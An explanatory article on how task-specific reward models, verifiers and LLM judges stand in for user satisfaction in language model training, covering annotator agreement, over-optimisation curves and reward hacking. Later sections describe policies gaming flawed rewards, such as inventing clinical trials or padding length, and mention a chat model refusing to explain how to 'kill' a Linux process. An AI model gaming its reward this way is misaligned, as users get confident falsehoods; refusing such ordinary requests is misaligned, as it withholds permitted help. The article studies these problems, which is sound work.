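# Task-specific reward models as stand-ins for user satisfaction in language model training

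## What are task-specific rewards, and what do they stand in for?

A task-specific reward is an automatic score that developers use to train a language model on one kind of work, such as solving maths problems, writing code or holding a conversation. During training, the model produces responses, a program or a second model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers want responses that satisfy users, but they cannot ask users about every response in a training run. The score is called a proxy reward because training maximises it in place of user satisfaction.

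### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based charities and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a Llama 3.1 model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his presidency and stopped.

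In the next stage, developers fine-tune the model on requests paired with good answers, which it learns to imitate token by token. This teaches it the question-and-answer format, but someone has to write or select each answer first.

Reinforcement learning removes that need because it works from scores of whole responses. Practitioners call the model at this stage the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt. The policy generates a response, the reward assigns it a score, and the update makes that response more or less probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which combined the stages in a form that later developers copied. About 40 contractors wrote demonstration answers for some 13,000 training prompts and ranked model outputs for 33,000. OpenAI trained a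 reward model on the rankings, then used its scores to train the policy on another 31,000 prompts.

### Four kinds of reward

InstructGPT used one learned reward for every task, but many developers now choose the reward to fit the task. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, code and checkpoints of a training run that does this, so it is a convenient case to examine.

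For mathematics, they used a verifier, a program that checks a response against a fixed standard. It tidies the final answer, compares it with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Their code verifier runs test cases on the program the policy wrote. For instructions with checkable constraints, a set of functions tests each constraint and returns 1 only if every constraint is met.

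A verifier's score doesn't depend on tone or charm. This prevents a model from raising its score through style alone, but it also means that training against a verifier does little for conversation. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), researchers trained the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in several ways and tested it on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark on which it originally scored 26.0. Training against verifiers left it between 25.0 and 27.2. Training against a reward model raised it to 31.4 with maths prompts and 45.9 with chat prompts. A language model judges the responses in Arena-Hard, and users might judge them differently.

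The reward model in that comparison was trained on preferences, and models of this kind are usually used for open-ended chat. Developers show pairs of responses to annotators, who are paid to compare or rate them, usually under written guidelines. The developers then train a model to score responses as the annotators would. Most of these are classifier reward models, which output a single number without written reasoning. Generative reward models write out reasoning or criteria before judging.

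An LLM judge is a general language model prompted with grading instructions, so it needs no preference data of its own. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used one for creative writing in *OMNI-THINKER*, where the judge compares two outputs and returns preferred, tie or dispreferred. Ettinger and colleagues had Qwen3 32B grade chat responses between 0 and 1, comparing them with a reference answer where one existed. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that judges can also label the comparisons used to train a reward model.

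A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge uses to score a response. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds that the criteria are tied to one prompt and that each specifies a distinct aspect of quality. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Five of its ten criteria are hard rules, such as listing exactly five artefacts and choosing each from a different culture and period. The other five are principles, such as engaging language and no redundancy. The judge marks each criterion, and a formula combines the marks into one number. Somebody has to decide how much each criterion counts in that formula. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that extending rewards to open-ended tasks in this way makes them depend strongly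 on the quality of the judge.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Annotators supply choices, and training needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score r and predicts how often people will prefer A to B from the difference between the scores alone:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If response A scores 2.3 and response B scores 1.3, the model predicts that people will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. To fit the scores, developers minimise −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the response the annotator chose. If the reward model scored that response one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scored it one point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

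InstructGPT's trained annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, about the rate the formula predicts for a one-point gap in scores. The formula treats disagreements as noise around a single underlying strength, even when annotators have different tastes. The scale also has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The InstructGPT team set one by shifting the scores so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged 0. There is therefore no obvious way to compare a chat score of 2.3 with a 1 from a maths verifier.

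### What training maximises

Left alone with a reward, a policy can drift towards any odd text that happens to score well. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for drifting:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy and π₀ a frozen copy of the model it started as. E means the average over prompts and the policy's responses. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty for a single response is β times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier that response has become. With β at 0.1, a response that is now twenty times as likely as before loses 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points of reward. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a rising proxy reward still improves the real goal. Some developers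 omit it, including Ettinger and colleagues, who reported neither over-optimisation nor instability.

With several tasks, the objective becomes a weighted sum. Li and colleagues define a task as a pair: a set of prompts Dₖ and a reward function Rₖ that applies to them. Their version of the penalty also has a separate price for each task, so that one can write:

maximise Σₖ wₖ · { E[Rₖ(x, y)] − βₖ · KL(π ‖ π₀) }, with x drawn from Dₖ

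The weight wₖ is how often training samples from task k. For the Olmo 3 reasoning model, the data held 104,869 prompts: 30,186 for maths, the same number for precise instruction following, 23,110 for coding and 21,387 for general chat. The weights were therefore roughly 29, 29, 22 and 20%. Ettinger and colleagues aimed for approximately equal shares, then favoured maths and instruction following because training on those seemed most effective in trial runs. They based the weights on benchmark results rather than on how often users ask for each kind of task. In this formula, each response receives only its own task's reward. Scoring one response in several ways requires an aggregation rule, which is a formula that combines several rewards into the one number that training maximises.

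Lambert describes a newer alternative to training on the sum directly. A developer uses task-specific rewards to train a separate specialist for each domain, then merges the specialists into one model by distillation, meaning that a student model learns to reproduce their outputs. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten.

Many of these runs use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four cover letters for one applicant, and a judge scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.22. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the update makes the last two letters more likely and the first two less likely. When scores are close together, the division magnifies small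 differences. With scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.54, the last letter gets +1.73, more than the 0.8 letter got, for a difference that may be only noise in the judge. Ettinger and colleagues omit the division because it inflates the weight of questions that are much too easy or much too hard.

### What "satisfaction" can mean

Lambert names actual user satisfaction as the true goal behind the proxy. Here, this means how well users judge that a response or conversation serves them. But that judgement depends on when they are asked and what they are asked about.

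One form of user satisfaction is the immediate reaction, such as a laugh, a thumbs-up, or a rating at the end of a chat. Annotators' comparisons come closest to this, but they are indirect. The InstructGPT team acknowledged that its annotators had not written the prompts and might misread what the user intended.

Completing a task does not always satisfy the user. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a web browser. A language model played users with different backgrounds, rephrased each of 74 tasks in their words and rated the outcome in character. The agent fully completed the task for these users in 646 runs, but only 62.7% of those runs earned the top rating of 5, and 25.9% earned 3 or less. When the agent received the original instructions, 84.1% of fully completed runs earned a 5. A user can also be satisfied when the agent fails the task. One simulated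 older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before anything was sent. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and the checker recorded a failure, but the user rated the run 5.

Those users were simulated, so the percentages may not carry over to people, but data from real users also show a loose connection. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant for hands-on tasks. Of the behaviours measured, progress through the task had the strongest positive correlation with ratings, at only 0.26. In *MemUse* (2026), a chatbot's accuracy on direct questions about earlier conversations had almost no correlation with satisfaction with the session (0.03), whereas working remembered facts naturally into the conversation had a modest one (0.29).

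Return visits are easy to count, which makes them attractive as a user signal (a recorded action taken as evidence of satisfaction), but they are ambiguous. People return because the last answer helped, or because it failed and they need another, and someone whose problem is solved may have no reason to return.

People also judge an answer later, after acting on it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asked for a rating after a chatbot conversation and again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave second ratings for 71 conversations. Trust changed most clearly, and most revisions were downward, often after people had checked the answer against other sources. The sample was very small, but a larger experiment, *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress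 Through Social Accountability* (2026), had a similar result. Users' willingness to recommend a chatbot was 0.86 standard deviations higher than in a control condition at first, and 0.32 higher two weeks later.

There is also a theoretical argument for waiting. *RLHS* (2025) proves that the more of the consequences evaluators see, the closer their choices come to those they would make with complete foresight. Ordinary preference training is the case in which they see none. The proof assumes that evaluators choose according to their real interests, apart from random error.

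No reward measures all of these. A verifier can check whether the task was completed, in a narrow sense. A preference-trained reward model or an LLM judge estimates the immediate reaction of someone other than the user. Return visits and second thoughts happen days after the reward is computed.

### A wedding toast

One request can combine most of these difficulties. For example, a man asks for a funny toast for his brother's wedding. Their family is Nigerian, the bride's is Korean, and grandparents from both sides will be there. He wants the toast to be under 250 words, tell how the couple met at a bus stop in Leeds, and end with a call to raise glasses in Yoruba and Korean.

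A verifier could count the words, search for "Leeds" and check the closing phrases against a list. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) distinguishes such mechanical constraints, which include word limits, from subjective qualities such as vivid language, and observes that LLM judges often assess both just by reading. A program is better at counting, but it would also pass forty words of gibberish that contained the right terms.

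A preference-trained reward model could tell a warm, fluent toast from a stiff one to the extent that annotators preferred warm, fluent toasts. Its score predicts which toast those annotators, who have never met either family, would pick when reading on a screen.

The developer could get closer to the request with a rubric. The criteria might require that the bus-stop story lead to a joke, that both families get comparable attention, that nobody's accent be the punchline, and that the speech sound natural when read aloud. An LLM judge can grade all of these, but it can tell whether a joke is present more reliably than whether anyone would laugh. A speech that gives both families comparable attention could also still include a remark that a particular grandmother would take as an insult.

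None of these scores measures the rest. The man may grin at the draft on his phone (his immediate reaction), deliver it without a hitch (task completion), and come back next month for help with a cover letter. These outcomes don't show whether both sides of the room laughed, or whether his brother is glad he said it when he watches the video a year later.

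## How closely do reward scores track what users want?

In the wedding toast example, every score missed part of what the man wanted, even before any model was trained on those scores. Researchers can measure this initial gap by scoring existing responses and comparing the scores with people's judgements. The gap arises because developers ask annotators instead of users, the reward model copies the annotators imperfectly, and its score covers one response while the user cares about the whole conversation. Even an accurate reward model can be a bad one to train against.

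### Annotators and users

The 72.6% agreement rate among InstructGPT's annotators was normal for this kind of work. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier study of text summarization, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Using the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so some of the disagreement was noise that extra votes can remove.

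A more recent dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has 40,476 annotated samples and a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and this weighting penalises opposite verdicts much more than slight differences. The figure isn't comparable with 72.6%, but it means that annotators rarely reached opposite verdicts.

Both figures measure consistency among annotators, who could all misjudge the user in the same way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also reports that InstructGPT's annotators were told to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. Annotators and users would probably differ most on those prompts.

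Agreement drops when annotators have to guess what someone else would like. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators compared each of 175 pairs of dialogues and judged which system the user would find more satisfying, leaving task success aside. They agreed 47.4% of the time when "about the same" counted as an answer, and 65.1% when ties were excluded. Without ties, two LLM judges agreed with the annotators 76.3% of the time on average, more often than the annotators agreed with each other. So an LLM judge can match annotators fairly well even when no one has asked the users how satisfied they were.

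Often the annotator or judge lacks information that only the user has. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 inferred users' preferences from their feedback, such as a complaint about the previous answer, and then wrote responses that fitted those preferences. When GPT-4 compared these responses with ordinary ones without seeing the inferred preferences, it often chose the ordinary ones. When it was shown the preferences, its choices came closer to what users had asked for. But a user complains only after seeing a response, so a reward computed on that response could not have used the complaint. Even with the preferences written out, human experts agreed with each other on only 63% of comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 57%.

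*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports a similar result from a very small sample. Human raters agreed on 94% of comparisons for the original prompts and 40% for the personalised versions. The second figure has a margin of error of 43 percentage points, so it is only suggestive.

### How well reward models predict people's choices

The InstructGPT team divided its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the training groups and 69.6% of choices by the fifth group.

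Annotators' disagreement limits how well any reward model can predict their choices, so whether 72.4% is a good score depends on that limit. The agreement rate alone is not enough to determine it, because the limit also depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If annotators were unanimous on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would agree about 72.6% of the time, and no model could predict their individual choices more often than that. InstructGPT's reward model would already be at the limit. If every pair were equally contested, the same agreement rate would mean that each annotator took the majority side 83.6% of the time (0.836² + 0.164² ≈ 0.726). A perfect model would then score 83.6%, about 11 points more than InstructGPT's. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the usual maximum accuracy of reward models at 60–75% and called for research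 into the true upper bounds.

Newer reward models do no better when tested on real users' votes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, which includes 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter their own prompts, see answers from two unnamed models and pick one. The person voting also wrote the prompt, so no annotator stands in for the user. With ties excluded, guessing would score 50%. The best reward model scored 66.6%, and a group of LLM judges scored 68.6%. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 59.2% and 64.6% for eight widely used reward models on the same test. These results don't mean that reward models have become worse since InstructGPT, because the votes came from 6,120 people with no shared guidelines and the answers came from 20 strong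 chatbots, which makes the choices harder to predict.

Reward models also make mistakes on questions with right answers, so differences in taste cannot explain all their errors. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly gave reward models one good response and three bad ones, so guessing would score 25%. The best model overall chose correctly 98.4% of the time when the bad responses were off-topic, 84.6% when they contained factual errors and 77.6% on maths. It scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, which a few lines of code could check without error.

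### From single responses to conversations

Chat logs contain little evidence of what users thought. Peng and colleagues classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Shi and colleagues looked at 148,715 whole conversations and found signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 and of satisfaction in 5,447. Satisfied users mostly ask for the next thing or leave, so researchers can learn more from logs about failure than about success.

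Reward models trained on preferences are not very good at recognising responses that users accepted. Peng and colleagues tested several on 948 responses that had drawn either positive or negative feedback, and a model they had trained on WildChat feedback separated the two groups significantly better. However, the test favoured their model, because the same labelling method had produced both the test labels and the model's training data, and because the test compared scores across different prompts. Scores from a Bradley–Terry model have no natural zero, so such a model could rank the possible answers to each prompt well and still do badly on this test.

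Asking users to rate each turn measures their satisfaction more directly. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 ratings from 90 people, many of them students, who had planned trips, gifts, recipes or courses of study with a chatbot in Chinese. Scores from LLM judges given no information about the person correlated with the ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21. A judge given a summary of the person's earlier conversations and ratings reached 0.36, but simply reusing the person's score for a similar earlier turn reached 0.33.

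Much of what the summary added may therefore have been information about how generously each person rates. Differences in generosity matter less for training than the low correlations suggest. If one user gives nearly everything a 5 and another gives nearly everything a 3, the difference cancels out when an algorithm such as GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt. Differences in what people like still affect that comparison. The judge was also a small model, Qwen3-8B; with GPT-5.4-mini, the correlation was 0.42 on a subset of 20 users.

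LLM judges can also agree with each other more than with people. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which evaluated healthcare chatbots, two judges gave almost everything close to top marks. Their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other and 0.13 with human annotators' scores.

*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) reports better results for programming, with a model's satisfaction scores for real coding conversations matching manual review in over 87% of cases. However, the reviewers could read the user's next message, which might thank the chatbot or point out a bug. They were recognising satisfaction after the user had expressed it, whereas a reward model has to predict it from the response.

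A different problem with scoring the whole conversation is that satisfaction may not track task success. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, studied customer-service agents talking to simulated customers. Three people rated 150 of the conversations for satisfaction, and a mostly automatic check established whether the customer's task had been completed. Of the conversations the raters found satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a satisfying rating did not indicate success. The study also included deliberately impaired agents. Among these, the raters gave the highest score, 4.6 out of 7, to a version whose conversation broke off in the middle of the task.

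These raters were onlookers, so the result covers only satisfaction judged immediately from the text. A real customer would presumably become less satisfied when the refund failed to arrive. Two LLM judges closely reproduced the human ratings, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.83, so training on such a judge would also reward the policy for how satisfying its text seems, regardless of whether the refund arrives.

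### Accuracy and usefulness for training

Lambert and Calandra argued that a reward model that predicts people's choices well will not necessarily train a good policy. They called this problem objective mismatch, a term from research on agents that learn a model of their surroundings and use it to decide what to do. Such a model is trained to make accurate predictions, but the most accurate model is not always the one that helps the agent complete its task.

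Language model training has three parts with separate objectives. The reward model learns from a fixed dataset, the policy learns to raise the reward model's score with responses that are not in that dataset, and developers evaluate the policy with benchmarks, judges or human ratings. Developers commonly treat a rising reward as a sign that the policy is improving, which assumes that reward and evaluation results rise together. In a position paper, Lambert and Calandra pointed out that nobody had proved this. They relied on examples such as a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process.

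Frick and colleagues tested how closely reward scores track the preferences of real users. They used each of nine popular reward models to pick better and worse responses to the same 8,000 prompts. They then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of choices using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Users of Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models and three unaltered ones.

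The best of the nine reward models raised the policy's arena score from 1178 to 1216, so users would prefer the trained version to the original about 55% of the time. Four others, including one with 340 billion parameters, left the policy slightly below where it started, though within the margin of error. All nine had been chosen partly for doing well on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, yet higher RewardBench scores went with lower arena scores. Accuracy on the Chatbot Arena data predicted arena scores much better, with a correlation of 0.77. This is encouraging, but the correlation comes from only nine reward models and one policy.

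The experiment also suggests that accuracy on close comparisons matters more for training than accuracy in ranking chatbots. The best reward model ranked the 20 chatbots in almost the same order as users did (a rank correlation of 0.93), even though it matched only 66.6% of individual votes, because errors on single comparisons average out over thousands of votes. But a reward model's skill at ranking chatbots had almost no relation to how well it trained the policy. Training depends on comparisons between responses to one prompt by one model, and these are often close. Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar weakness in LLM judges. Their main judge's ranking of 25 agents had a correlation of 0.94 with actual task success. But when two agents had nearly equal success rates, the judge favoured the worse one 31% of the time, compared with under 1% when the rates were far apart.

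Malik and colleagues compared two ways of using a reward model. In the first, best-of-n, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one, so the policy never changes. With n at 16, the RewardBench 2 scores of 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked. In the second, the researchers used 17 reward models to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT. The table below shows four of their results. Its last two columns are average scores on different sets of benchmark tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO.

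| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tülu 8B RL | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tülu 8B SFT, weaker | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tülu 8B SFT, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model in the first row was the best of the four at picking responses, but PPO training with it barely improved the policy. The policy was a Tülu model, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models built from a different line of models did much worse in PPO. Within the Tülu line, reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.7 produced almost equally good policies. Very bad reward models did produce bad policies. The researchers concluded that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

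The policies were measured on benchmarks rather than by asking users, and benchmark results can also diverge from user satisfaction. The survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in user satisfaction between the top three consumer chat platforms, even though models often change places on the leaderboards. It suggests that response style, interface and price may matter more once models are good enough.

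### Why this is not overfitting

A model that overfits has memorised its training examples. Its accuracy rises on those examples and falls on new examples of the same task, so developers can detect this by holding some data back. Lambert contrasts this with a policy that gets better at earning reward on both old and new prompts, when the reward was an imperfect measure from the start.

For example, a developer trains a policy on 9,000 chat prompts and holds back 1,000. The reward model has learned its annotators' slight preference for confident answers. After training, the average reward on the held-back prompts has risen from 1.0 to 2.0, the same increase as on the training prompts, so there is no sign of overfitting. But the policy may now present guesses as facts, and the people who wrote the held-back prompts may prefer the old answers. Adding more prompts wouldn't help, because the policy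 would learn the same habit from them.

Reward models can overfit to their training data, and testing them on held-out data reveals this. InstructGPT's reward models were 2.8 percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of annotators who had not contributed training data. But held-out annotator data can't measure how much annotators' preferences differ from users' preferences.

### Tasks with checkable answers

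Reward scores track what users want most closely when a program can check the result. A maths verifier, for example, doesn't rely on annotators, who may misread the request. Reward models are much less reliable than verifiers on such tasks. On five benchmarks with checkable answers, the best reward model that Frick and colleagues tested preferred a correct response to an incorrect one only 69% of the time on average.

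Checking is especially useful when the text alone does not show whether the task was done. Bodhwani and colleagues tested LLM judges on a set of conversations, 40.2% of which had failed. Among the conversations approved by a judge that saw only the dialogue, 32.7% had failed. The share was 20.0% for a judge given the customer's goal and a record of the agent's actions.

However, a correct result can come with a poor explanation. The human raters in that study also scored clarity, respect and perceived helpfulness, and these scores correlated only weakly with task success (between -0.17 and 0.17). Rewarding success alone would therefore do little to make the conversations clearer or more respectful.

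Reward scores can also leave out length. A maths verifier gives 1 to both a correct four-line solution and a correct four-page one, although a student revising the method and an engineer who needs the number would want different lengths. A program has no target length to check against unless the user states a word limit.

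## Why does optimising a reward too hard make answers worse?

Training searches for responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because of an error in the reward. Early on, good responses are easy to find, so reward and quality rise together. Later, the easy improvements run out, and errors in the reward account for more and more of the top-scoring responses. If users dislike those responses, quality falls while the reward keeps rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

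### How a rare error takes over

Suppose a policy answers medical questions, and one response in 1,000 cites a clinical trial that doesn't exist. The reward model scores these responses 5 because they look well researched, but their true quality is −2. It scores all other responses correctly, and their quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer uses best-of-n to choose each answer.

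| Responses sampled (n) | Chance that at least one cites an invented trial | Average reward of the chosen response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | −2.0 |

Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 100 improves the chosen answer. With 1,000 samples, the chosen answer is on average slightly worse than one picked at random, although its reward is even higher. The reward model judges 99.9% of responses correctly, so an accuracy test on ordinary responses would hardly reveal the problem.

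Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the policy. Each time a response with an invented trial earns a 5, the update makes such responses more likely, until the policy invents a trial every time. This is reward hacking, which means earning proxy reward through a flaw in the reward without serving the goal.

### The gold-model experiment

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of many responses at many stages of training, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million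 to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and found a formula for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

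R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, in standard deviations, and log is the natural logarithm. The coefficient a describes the early improvement, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors then lower the score. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of samples:

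KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain is d − 0.25d². Its slope is 1 − 0.5d, which reaches zero at d = 2.

| d | KL (nats) | n | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

A developer who samples 22,000 responses per prompt gets the same quality as one who samples six, for about 3,500 times the computation.

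The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually than the best-of-n curve. It peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, while the best-of-n curve does so at twice its own peak distance. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL to achieve the same improvement, so KL can't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

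Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* hardly changed as the proxy grew, while *b* shrank. In the worked example, halving *b* would double the peak gain to 2, but reaching that peak would take 24 million samples per prompt. With 150 samples per prompt, halving *b* would raise the gain from 1 to 1.5.

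More comparisons also helped, though the improvement didn't follow a simple formula. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to the reward didn't change the gold score the policy reached at a given KL, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend on their training settings.

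Results vary a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge". Among 100 samples, it was a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score (0.90 instead of 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 instead of 0.48).

### Why the curve turns down

Random noise in the reward can't explain the fall. If the reward equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both average zero, then the expected quality of a response with reward s is:

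s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. Expected quality is lower than the reward, but it keeps rising as the reward rises.

Answers get worse only if the proxy reward model's errors grow as optimisation changes the policy. Gao and colleagues attributed this growth mainly to the policy producing responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might almost always be better in that data, so the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers longer than any the proxy has seen, and the extra length no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other InstructGPT experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

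This also helps explain why a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how hard a developer can optimise against it. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, proved that for small amounts of optimisation the gain in human-rated quality is approximately:

A·√KL + B·KL

This has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, with B in place of −b. If quality is measured in standard deviations, A is √2 times the correlation between the reward and human ratings, so the worked example's a = 1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. But B depends on the quality of responses with very high or very low rewards, which can't be determined from the overall correlation. Quality can therefore rise at the same initial rate under two rewards with the same correlation, but peak at very different levels.

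### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of the amount of comparison data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then found the highest gold score that each proxy could reach by best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. The peak gain rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons (R² of 0.97 to 0.99). With noisy labels, a third of which disagreed with the gold scores, R² was still about 0.95 to 0.96. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well.

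If the gain is proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, it grows slowly as data is added. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 11%.

Aouad and colleagues also analysed a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution. They proved that the gain is limited by roughly the square root of KL or of log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Once KL exceeds about log M, moving the policy further can't increase the gain, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide it. For 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6 nats. This gives developers a rough rule for when to stop, but the experiments used best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of existing responses, so they did not test the rule on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

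### Hackable rewards

It might seem possible to avoid the problem with a reward that is incomplete but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed that this is almost never possible. They call two rewards a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the averages of each reward that a policy receives. If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ is the true goal, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy but gives a worse result on the true goal.

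They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, this reversal can't happen as long as the robot follows a fixed plan.

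Once the robot can act at random, even the second proxy is hackable. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy, and its work is worth 1.5 to the owner. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time, the proxy score rises to 0.6 and the value to the owner drops to 0.6. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all random policies are allowed, a pair of rewards can avoid being hackable only if one of them gives every policy the same score or both rank all policies in the same order. Language models choose their words at random, so the result applies to them. Unless a reward ranks policies exactly as user satisfaction does, some change to the policy will raise the reward and lower satisfaction.

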